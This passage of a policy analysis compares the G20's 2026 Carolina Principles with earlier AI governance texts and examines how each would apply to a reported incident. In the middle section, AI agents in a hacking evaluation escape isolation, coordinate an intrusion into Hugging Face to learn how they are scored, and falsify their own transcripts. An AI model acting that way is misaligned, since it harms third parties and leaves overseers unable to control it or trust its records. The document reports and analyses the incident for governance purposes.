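A better case for the Carolina Principles is that existing regulators know their fields and can act while a parliament is still debating how to define AI. Rules written early can also fail to fit later technology. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis pointed out that a law written five years earlier would have covered a completely different technology from generative AI. According to notes published as *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he would first strengthen existing rules in fields such as health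 and transport, much as aim III.1 suggests. But he also wanted people to understand and test frontier systems in the meantime, which no Carolina aim covers.

The ministers' text is also less reactive than Huang's advice, since aim III.5 lets regulators respond to new capabilities before an accident.

The first argument against sector-specific regulation is that it covers the uses of a model and can miss dangers in the model itself. For example, a hospital might use a general-purpose model to summarise records, while a bank uses the same model to answer customers and a student uses it at home. The health regulator can check the hospital's product and the financial regulator can check the bank's. Neither has a reason to check whether the underlying model would help the student make a virus, because that falls outside medical and financial services. Aim III.2 leaves room for a law on frontier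 models to fill this gap, but the ministers didn't encourage anyone to write one.

Acting afterwards also works only if the harm can still be repaired. Rozen and Whittington reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the ministers not to restrict open-weight models, whose core elements anyone can obtain. Such models have advantages for countries that don't want to depend on a few American companies, but a regulator who discovers a serious flaw after release can't recall every copy. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who now works for OpenAI, has predicted AI agents that have no owner. Their weights would be spread so widely that no human could "pull the plug", as he put it in a memo quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He may be wrong, but if he is right, a rule that applies only after the first harm will come too late.

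Some of this harm was no longer hypothetical when Huang spoke, even by his own standard. After the meeting Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Bloomberg that the recent attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely and prepare for such risks together, but the text she had just accepted mentions neither.

### Hassabis, Altman and the alternative at the meeting

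When Hassabis called on the G20 to set up safety tests, he had already published a detailed plan. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by industry and supervised by the federal government.

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores above them counts as a frontier model. Models from most startups and universities would fall below the line and be exempt.
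2. The developer voluntarily hands over the model up to 30 days before release.
3. Testers look for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition of selling the model in the United States.

If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Hassabis told Axios in July that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

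The plan answers the objection about delay fairly well, since 30 days is a short wait and most developers would not wait at all. Its weak point is independence, because the companies would pay for the body and at first would help design the tests. Hassabis accepted that the body would eventually need secret tests of its own, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them.

Hassabis disagrees with the Carolina Principles mainly about whether earlier technologies are a useful guide to AI. In the preamble, the ministers advised governments to learn from mature technologies. Hassabis thinks human-level AI "cannot be compared to standard technological breakthroughs", including the internet, and is closer to the discovery of fire. If so, the lessons of earlier technologies may be of little use for the most powerful models. But if the ministers are right, special tests could hold up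 a technology that existing regulators can manage. Nobody can settle this in advance. Still, a month of unnecessary testing does far less harm than a disaster that a test would have caught, so Hassabis being wrong would probably do less damage than the ministers being wrong.

OpenAI's Sam Altman took a position between Huang's and Hassabis's. He told ministers that using AI was "non-negotiable" but that "worry is warranted", because worry is how people anticipate problems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks* contrasts his remarks with Huang's. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quotes him criticising both "doomerism" and "blind optimism", and saying that working closely with public safety institutes will matter more as models improve.

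Altman said he suspected that from now on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", according to Axios. (Alignment means getting a model to do what its makers intend.) A company that delays a release for this reason has decided that the delay is worth what it gives up by waiting. But this was only a suspicion, and Altman was about to release a model and promised "much, much, much more capable" ones soon in the same interview. Critics add that large companies such as OpenAI can gain from regulation that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. That doesn't make the risks he described any smaller, but it is a good reason to look closely at the rules he would favour.

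### Which changes are reversals

A change counts here as a reversal only if the new advice works against the earlier advice. The harms, tests for danger and limits missing from the Carolina Principles all count as omissions, because a government can pursue all 24 aims and still ask developers to address those harms, run those tests and observe those limits. The New Delhi summit declaration had left out most of the same things six months earlier.

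The G20 kept security and the idea that stricter rules should go with greater risk, although the ministers put that idea in the Chapel Hill statement rather than in the principles. It also kept risk management, but only inside sandboxes, whereas the 2019 principles made it a duty in every phase of an AI system's life.

On delay, the G20 came closest to reversing its own earlier position. In 2019 the ministers expected AI actors to keep risks within reason, and did not mention what might be lost through caution. In 2026 they expected regulators to consider that loss and to focus new rules on gaps in existing law. The burden of justification has therefore moved from developers, who had to show that a system was safe enough, to regulators, who now have to show that slowing it down is worth the loss. The two expectations are compatible, since a regulator can consider the losses from delay and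 still insist on safety. But a government that reads only the newer text will start with the regulator's burden rather than the developer's.

The Carolina Principles reverse the Bletchley Declaration's position on frontier AI, but not the G20's, since the G20 had never singled out the most powerful models. Fifteen G20 countries agreed at Bletchley in 2023 that those models pose dangers of their own. In 2026 nearly all of the same governments supported the Carolina preamble, which stresses what technologies have in common.

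American practice has changed much less than the text. The United States proposed principles with no special treatment for frontier AI, but was already treating frontier models differently at home. Axios reported that the voluntary framework used in the review of OpenAI's Astra can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. After the June order that took Anthropic's newest models offline, French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*.

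## Accountability, transparency and rights: who must answer to whom

The 2019 G20 principle on accountability applies to all AI actors. Later texts narrowed the group. The G7 wrote its code for organisations developing the most advanced systems, and the Seoul commitments cover only the companies that made them. The Carolina Principles leave this group out. All 24 aims are for governments, mostly in their role as investors in new technology, customers for it or promoters of it.

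The G20 ministers used the word "accountability" once in that text, in aim I.4, under which governments would simplify research grants "while ensuring transparency and accountability". This probably means that researchers should still be able to show how they spent public money. The aim does not address how a technology behaves once people use it.

The G20 ministers used a broader phrase in the Chapel Hill statement, listing "transparent institutional accountability" among the conditions for using AI successfully in public services, along with good data, computing power and trained staff. A benefits office that sorts claims with AI should presumably answer for the results. The phrase is the closest either document comes to the 2019 principle, but it leaves out private companies, including the one that sold the office its system. The ministers also presented accountability as a way to help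 adoption succeed, and did not mention what the office owes to claimants.

There is a fair case for the new text to address governments, since only they can compel a company to act, and Aim III.1 refers to the "enforcement tools" of existing regulators. But the aim is to govern the "use" of technologies, and an AI system can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

### What people can expect to be told

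"Transparency" or "transparent" appears three times in the Carolina Principles, about research grants, public purchasing and the procedures companies follow to get approval. Each time, the government should be open, mainly towards researchers and businesses. Start-ups do need to know what regulators expect of them, but none of the 24 aims is about AI actors being open with the public and with the people their systems affect, as the G20 ministers wanted in 2019.

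Suppose a city refuses a woman's application for housing benefit based on an AI system's recommendation. Under the 2019 principles, the city is an AI actor because it operates the system. It should tell her that AI was involved and explain the reasons in plain terms and enough detail for her to challenge the refusal.

Under the G7 code, the developer should have published the model's limits and test results. Her lawyer might use them to argue that the model is unreliable, but they wouldn't explain why the city turned her down. Explaining that decision is a separate duty from documenting the model. The Seoul commitments would help her even less, because the frameworks that companies promised to publish cover severe risks such as biological weapons.

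If the city's government followed the Carolina Principles, it would apply its existing administrative law. If that law entitled the person affected by a decision to reasons and an appeal, she would be better off than under the 2019 principles, because she could go to court. Without such a law, she would have nothing to rely on unless her government filled the gap under aim III.2, which the ministers did not particularly encourage it to do.

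### From human rights to "fundamental freedoms"

The 2019 G20 AI Principles state that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". None of these three terms appears in the Carolina Principles or the Chapel Hill statement. The Carolina preamble has one sentence on the subject: "These principles respect and uphold members' commitments to fundamental freedoms." The Chapel Hill statement similarly mentions "respect for fundamental freedoms". The only rights the Carolina Principles name are intellectual property rights.

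The new sentence is narrower in two ways. International lawyers usually write of "human rights and fundamental freedoms" together, and "fundamental freedoms" alone most readily suggests freedom of speech, religion and assembly. It fits less well with equal treatment, the right that a biased lending or hiring system is most likely to violate. The sentence also protects only members' existing commitments, which differ. China, for example, signed the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

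The requirement to show respect has also moved, from the organisations that build and run AI in 2019 to the principles themselves in 2026. The 2026 sentence therefore mainly reassures governments that nothing in the text conflicts with their existing commitments, and it contains no instruction for companies.

The loss is real but easy to exaggerate. China and Russia accepted the 2019 wording, and it probably didn't change how either government uses AI. Such wording is mostly useful to campaigners, opposition politicians and others who want to hold a government or company to it. They can still quote the 2019 text, and the G20 leaders' list of AI issues from Johannesburg also includes human rights.

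### The binding treaty, and why it does not bind yet

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a better place to look for enforceable rights. The Council is a human rights organisation with a much wider membership than the European Union, and countries outside it may also join the convention. The Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty on keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

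The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights had 21 signatories in late October 2026 but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Four G20 countries have signed: Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which signed in September 2024 under President Biden. China, India and Russia have not signed.

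The treaty takes effect just over three months after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The European Union's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect before April 2027.

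The treaty also binds companies less firmly than the word "binding" suggests. Governments must apply its rules to their own use of AI, but for private companies they need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that suits the treaty's purpose. Norway has declared that it will apply the main principles and obligations to companies directly. The European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". A government that ratified could therefore regulate its AI industry fairly lightly. It would still have accepted more than any G20 member did at Chapel Hill, because Article 24 requires it to report regularly to the other parties on what it has done.

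### Who checks whether anyone keeps a promise

In 2019 the G20 recommended that governments gather evidence "to assess progress in the implementation of these principles". The Carolina Principles contain no similar recommendation, so follow-up depends on whether someone outside the G20 decides to do it.

| Text | Who reports | Who checks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation and 2019 G20 AI Principles | Governments, to an OECD database | The OECD, which compiles and reviews the entries | 1,020 policy initiatives by January 2024 |
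| G7 code | Companies, to the OECD | The OECD, for completeness only | Reports from about 44 organisations |
| Seoul commitments | Companies, in published frameworks | No official body | Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments that ratify | The other parties | None until it takes effect |
| Carolina Principles | Nobody | Nobody | None |

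Most of this evidence is documents. The OECD can count national strategies, but a strategy is weak evidence that, for example, a bank now explains its decisions. The Hiroshima reports are hard to verify, and the University of Toronto's scores for G20 members on AI measured only a promise to cooperate and continue discussions.

The Seoul commitments raise a harder problem because outsiders can't check whether a company keeps its promise to stop developing a model that is too dangerous. They can see whether it has published a safety framework, but the company holds the test results. If a model never leaves the laboratory, outsiders may not even know it exists. They learned of one such model in July 2026 because it attacked another company.

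### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and meant to keep the AI agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the exercises were scored. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

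The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

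| Text | Before the attack | Afterwards | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 G20 AI Principles | Manage risks in every phase; keep traceable records | Answer for how the system functioned | OpenAI, as an AI actor |
| G7 code, 2023 | Test for hacking skills in a secure environment | Work towards sharing information about the incident | OpenAI, as a developer of advanced AI |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Test and evaluate frontier models for safety | Nothing specific | Frontier developers |
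| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Set a threshold; stop if safeguards can't keep risk below it | Reassess the risk; be open about how the framework works | OpenAI, as a signatory |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nobody in particular |
| Carolina Principles, 2026 | Apply existing rules for the field | Update rules and fill gaps | Governments |

The 2019 principles fit the case surprisingly well. Testing is a phase of a system's lifecycle, so OpenAI's risk management should have covered it. AI actors should also keep records good enough to allow "responses to inquiry", which is what investigators needed. But the ministers assumed the records would be accurate, and traceability is much less useful if a system can edit its own logs. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, although only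 on a small scale.

The G7 code applies better to the testing, since it lists hacking skills as a risk and recommends secure environments. It applies less well to what happened next, because it recommends watching for incidents after a model's release, and this prototype was unreleased. The code sets no deadline for sharing information about incidents, and OpenAI could reasonably claim to have done so by publishing a technical report and letting outside researchers in.

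Under the Seoul commitments, OpenAI should have asked whether its safeguards were good enough to keep developing the prototype, but it would also have answered that question itself. The commitments would have been more useful if someone outside the company had been entitled to see the evidence before July.

The Carolina Principles would not have required anything of OpenAI. The regulatory sandboxes in Part II have little to do with the technical "sandbox" the agents escaped, a sealed computing environment that the company ran without a regulator. The Chapel Hill statement supports risk-based approaches, but that support does not cover testing either, although the ministers agreed to the statement seven weeks after the attack and a week after METR published its findings.

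The Council of Europe convention would not have settled the matter either, even if it had been in force and the United States had ratified it. Article 3 excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could dispute whether a break-in at a software platform falls under that exception. The European Union's declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them, and it is unclear whether testing a prototype counts as using it.

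### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI invited METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and Redwood Research helped. OpenAI chose the dates and the seven questions that the investigators could study, and it could remove any non-public information from their account. The investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's plan to prevent a repetition. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits.

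The investigators admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. They also credited OpenAI for asking them back twice and supplying more data each time.

A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had received the good publicity of an independent inquiry without the scrutiny. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the law gives the National Transportation Safety Board when it investigates American air crashes, and suggested legislation for incidents above a set severity. This seems right for serious cases. A company that lets investigators in voluntarily deserves some credit, but the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to do so. None of the international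 texts gives outside investigators a right of access.

### Does existing law already cover it?

Supporters of the Carolina approach can reply that governments may not need a special text on AI accountability, because hacking is already a crime and companies are already liable for many kinds of harm. David Sacks made roughly this argument to the G20 ministers when he spoke of "a thicket of laws".

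Criminal law is hard to apply here. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, dates from the 1980s and generally depends on what a person intended. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) pointed out in *AI Gone Rogue*, an August note to their law firm's clients, that no court had decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They think prosecutors could rely on a provision about recklessly causing damage, because OpenAI ran a capable hacking model with reduced safeguards and a link to the outside world.

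A weakness in Cohen and colleagues' theory is that the provision covers reckless damage only when someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers. They also cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further instructions from him. But Morris released his program on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying, however badly, to contain its agents.

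British law may have the same gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the British law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether carelessly releasing an AI system that can do this kind of damage should itself be a crime. The firm thinks the agents' actions would probably have been criminal under the American statute if a person had done them.

A victim could also sue for negligence, which does not require an intention to hack. The victim would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Showing this should become easier as such incidents become more common, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

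### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 under two broad state laws, one against unfair competition and the other against public nuisances. Under these laws, he doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company meant to break into anything. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while misleading the public about its precautions (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, change its practices and give up any profits from the practices the state considers risky.

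OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The fact that other companies have the same problem is a poor defence for any one of them, though it is a reason to regulate them all.

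The California Attorney General's Office makes several allegations, all still unproven, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The most important for this comparison is that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that it broke its own internal policies. If the court agrees, a voluntary statement about safety will have had legal consequences. That would make texts such as the Seoul commitments more valuable than they look, because they lead companies to state publicly what they will do. The Carolina Principles produce no such statements, so a court would have nothing from them to compare with a company's conduct.

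The risk is that careful lawyers will advise companies to promise less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) partly addresses this by making something like the Seoul promise a legal duty. Large developers must publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models, review it every year and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the National Law Review.

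Even this law appears not to cover the July attack on Hugging Face. A developer's loss of control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), and no account of the attack mentions either. The public would not have seen an incident report anyway, because such reports are exempt from public records requests and the state will not publish its first summary until 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). The front page of the complaint does not cite the Act, though an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law.

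According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This came out through the suit, not through voluntary reporting. Even though Bonta used subpoenas, he complains that the company gave him mostly blog posts, other public material and redacted letters.

Existing law can therefore reach a case like this one, but only slowly. The suit came four months after the attack and a judgment could take years, while developers continue to test more capable models. Controls on release are no substitute because, as Lawfare points out, OpenAI had already delayed releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, at the US government's request, and the harm occurred in a test. The same article warns against concluding simply that "we need regulation". A rule would have to cover testing to have made any difference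 in July. A government that wanted such a rule could find support in aim III.2 of the Carolina Principles, which allows for new regulation where a framework "cannot adequately address" something new. A computer-crime law that depends on a human intruder's intent is a good example of such a framework.

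## How governments have read and used the text since September 2026

No G20 government seems to have changed a law because of the Carolina Principles in the three months since Chapel Hill. Members have mostly used the text to support positions they already held, which its 24 aims and clause on national circumstances make easy. Their readings still matter because the influence of a non-binding text depends on people choosing to cite it.

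### Washington and Beijing

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, Howard Lutnick called the agreement "a historic moment of unity". Michael Kratsios said G20 countries had recognised that "flexible policy frameworks crafted to promote innovation will drive economic growth and prosperity". At the closing press conference, he described the American message as "very simple: we want more growth and innovation around the world", according to The Star.

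The ministers were more cautious than Kratsios. Their Chapel Hill statement says that "well-designed, proportionate, and adaptable" frameworks "can encourage innovation", whereas he was sure that flexible ones "will" bring growth. Curi reports that American officials and the visiting executives also presented the United States as a model for other countries and contrasted its lighter rules with the European Union's. The other members had agreed to promote innovation, but neither document presents the United States as a model, and both call on members to develop their own policies.

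The Chinese outlet Yicai's report on the meeting mentioned the joint statement as preparation for the leaders' summit but left out the Carolina Principles. It focused on the vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, who had called for a leading UN role and argued that open-source AI could narrow the gap between countries with and without advanced technology. He cited President Xi Jinping's call for countries to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Aim III.9 of the Carolina Principles supports voluntary cooperation, but a shared set of rules is close to what Kratsios had rejected in New Delhi.

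In the same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster called leading American models "distorted" and accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, The Star reported. If Chinese officials share that view, they may have found it easier to accept a text that never mentions safety.

A longer criticism followed on 11 September in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. In *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the principles serve American companies in two ways. Light regulation lowers their costs at home, and if other countries copy it, the companies gain markets for the chips, cloud services and models that Washington wants to export as a package. Meanwhile, the United States spreads technology to partners but withholds it from rivals, for example by restricting China's access to advanced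 chips. The researcher warns developing countries that they may find AI easier to adopt at first but then depend on foreign suppliers, because being able to use AI does not mean they can build it.

The link to exports is plausible, since Kratsios had been offering American AI packages to other governments for a year. The warning about dependence is reasonable, although aim III.9 supports "domestic technological capabilities". But the researcher repeats the mistaken claim that the principles discourage new regulators, and never mentions that China supported them. China probably gave up little by consenting, because it can still write its own rules and keep asking for a larger UN role.

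### The positions in between

The European Commission considers regulation and innovation compatible. Henna Virkkunen told Bloomberg after the meeting that the EU was eager to boost innovation, and she also warned of new threats from AI. "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries," she added. Her assessment of the agreement was more modest than that of Lutnick, who called it historic.

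Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, spoke mainly about using AI for "growth and prosperity", according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*. Canada went to Chapel Hill hoping to balance innovation with public trust and safety. It accepted the principles and signed a separate statement on AI safety in Paris two months later.

Britain also supported the Carolina Principles and published the Chapel Hill statement on its government website. Three weeks after the meeting, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he presented the country as an honest broker. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reports that he also said governments, not technology companies,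 must take the biggest decisions about AI. This position is compatible with the Carolina Principles, which are all aims for governments, but very different from Jensen Huang's advice to leave safety to companies.

### Business support and outside criticism

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, responded favorably. In *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity* (2026), its chief policy officer, Neil Bradley, praised Lutnick and Kratsios for building consensus and called for "sensible regulatory frameworks and pro-growth policies". His statement does not name the Carolina Principles. The Chamber ran the G20's official business forum in 2026, so it had a stake in the success of the American presidency.

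Outside critics seem to have written little about the principles themselves. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Tells G20 Governments to Back Off From Regulating AI* read them as asking governments not to write AI-specific rules "unless in extraordinary circumstances". That is stricter than the agreed wording, which refers to gaps in existing law, and those need not be extraordinary. But Gizmodo was writing during the meeting and relied on Reuters' account of what Kratsios planned to say.

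Other criticism concerns American policy more broadly. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump "a fool to say no regulation's needed" but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, makes a related argument in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, about how to make AI laboratories decide in the public interest. Both objections apply better to the "industry-led standards" in aim II.3 than to the preference for existing regulators in aim III.1, because an aviation or medical authority can already overrule a company.

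### Does the EU's AI Act fit the principles?

While ministers were in Chapel Hill, the European Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. A month earlier, it had gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August.

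The Carolina Principles don't seem to have made the Commission more hesitant to investigate AI companies. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The EU's 2024 AI Act is the most obvious candidate for a law that breaks the principles. It covers AI across the economy, and the Commission set up an AI Office that helps enforce it. But aims III.1 and III.2 both contain exceptions, and some parts of the Act fit those exceptions better than others.

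| Part of the AI Act | Existing sector rules first (III.1) | New rules only for gaps (III.2) |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products such as medical devices | Good fit: the usual product checks continue | Partial fit: AI requirements come on top of existing ones |
| AI in hiring and lending | Partial fit: employment and banking law still apply | Open to dispute: other laws already cover discrimination and personal data |
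| General-purpose models | No single sector to rely on | Good fit: older laws were not written for such models |

The case for the Act is strongest for general-purpose models, because they belong to no single sector. It is weaker for hiring, where an employer that rejects applicants because of their sex already breaks European law, with or without AI. An American negotiator could argue that the Act duplicates "existing protections" there. The EU could reply that discrimination law mostly helps after someone has been rejected, while the Act makes companies look for bias beforehand, and that rejected applicants often can't tell that software was to blame. Both sides have a fair argument, and the ministers did not specify how much overlap counts as duplication.

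Aim III.2 is also about "any new regulation", and the AI Act was two years old by then. Aim III.5, which advises governments to update existing rules that no longer suit the technology, is more relevant to the EU. Even if part of the Act did fit badly, the EU could cite the preamble's clause on national circumstances. The Act is therefore compatible with the Carolina Principles as written, though not with the version reported in the press, in which governments agreed to avoid new AI regulators.

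It is less clear whether the Act covers what happened at OpenAI in July. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes such testing. If they are right, the EU would need a new rule to cover it, and aim III.2 would support one.

### What the United States did at home

American officials urged other governments to show restraint while taking a close interest in frontier models. Pre-release reviews under the White House's unpublished framework were voluntary, but a company that depends on the government for contracts, export permissions or goodwill may not feel free to refuse.

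The government was more forceful in June, when it used export controls to bar foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Star describes the measure as brief and attributes it to concern that American adversaries could get models capable of powerful cyberattacks. The measure also cut off close allies in Europe. By September, no lasting restriction prevented American developers from sharing their models with Chinese customers.

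The concern was reasonable, since a model that can break into foreign networks is a security matter, but companies and civil liberties groups both objected to how the administration acted. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relays a Politico report that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. They particularly criticized the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

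American practice therefore fits poorly with aim III.3, which calls for clear, stable, transparent and predictable regulatory procedures. An unpublished framework isn't transparent, and few companies could have predicted the June order. The Chapel Hill statement also encourages members to "promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models". The bar came before the meeting, so it broke no promise, and Washington could cite the word "secure" to help justify another. But a foreign hospital that had built a service on one of the barred models would have found the AI Act easier to plan for.

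The debate over a permanent regulator is also awkward for the American position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in the proposal for a body modelled on FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers. The administration was still discussing it while American officials prepared to tell other G20 members not to create AI regulators.

Experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations thought such a body could work but listed several problems its designers would have to solve.

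- **Independence.** AI companies would pay the organisation that judges them. The experts compare this with credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the issuers they rated. They would use only non-industry money to write the safety specifications and let companies pay for shared testing equipment.
- **Secrecy.** The body would have early access to every leading laboratory's models, which would make it a prime target for spies. Its findings could themselves be sensitive, a problem FINRA has never had.
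- **Access.** Companies currently decide what evaluators may see, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements.
- **Measurement.** Testers have no settled method for judging frontier models, and a certificate says little about a system that changes after the test.

The experts also expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards. That reluctance is a problem for any plan in which the United States tests frontier models for everyone else. The June order probably increased it by showing allies that Washington could cut off access without warning.

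Rivalry within the administration also slowed decisions. Curi reports that the Department of Commerce and the White House technology office were competing for influence over AI policy, although a White House spokesperson called this "fake news". Commerce controls both export restrictions and the centre that tests AI models, while one source described the technology office as "thinkers" without such powers. The administration had also not settled on a replacement for Biden's rule on exporting advanced chips and models. This uncertainty would have made it hard for other governments to model their policies on the American one.

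### Safety returns in other forums

Warnings about frontier AI had reached the G20 before the ministers agreed on the Carolina Principles. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Gizmodo reported that he wrote to the finance ministers before they met in Asheville, warning that frontier AI posed financial and cyber risks that could easily cross borders. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had said in July that "innovation needs guardrails" because companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up.

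Three initiatives in November went further.

| Initiative | Backing by 5 December | Proposals on safety | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines or common limits on risk |
| Guterres's appeal, 23 November | The Secretary-General | A global framework with independent oversight | Governments would have to agree on it within a year |
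| Manchester Compact, 30 November | The British government | Human control; disclosure of risks and incidents; independent checks | Still a proposal |

France and Canada supported the Carolina Principles in September and signed the Paris Call, a text on safety, in November, which shows that a government could support both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed the Call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, The Next Web reported. The Call revives the G7 code's ideas of outside testing and sharing information about incidents. Without the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, it will probably do more to reinforce the habits of companies that already accept outside testers than to change those of other companies.

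Guterres wants something much broader, and Al Jazeera's report on his appeal gives a deadline of one year. That looks optimistic because the United States had voted against even a UN scientific panel on AI, and a framework with independent oversight would give an international body more authority than a panel that only studies the evidence.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Burnham announced the most important proposal for the G20 on 30 November. He told MPs that the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models, had written to him. The institute wrote that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy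 Burnham*, gives a transcript of the exchange.

Burnham thought self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for people to be able to intervene in advanced systems, for companies to report incidents and for independent safety checks. The Prime Minister's Office also lists beneficial use among the compact's subjects. Byrne, a Labour MP, noted that a parliamentary report published a fortnight earlier had set out many of the same principles.

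These proposals cover much of what the Carolina Principles leave out, but a government could support both. No sector's regulator is the obvious choice to supervise a company that uses its models to design better ones inside its own laboratory. Britain could therefore present self-improving AI as a "novel consideration" for which aim III.2 allows new rules. That would be a better negotiating strategy than asking the United States to abandon a text it sponsored.

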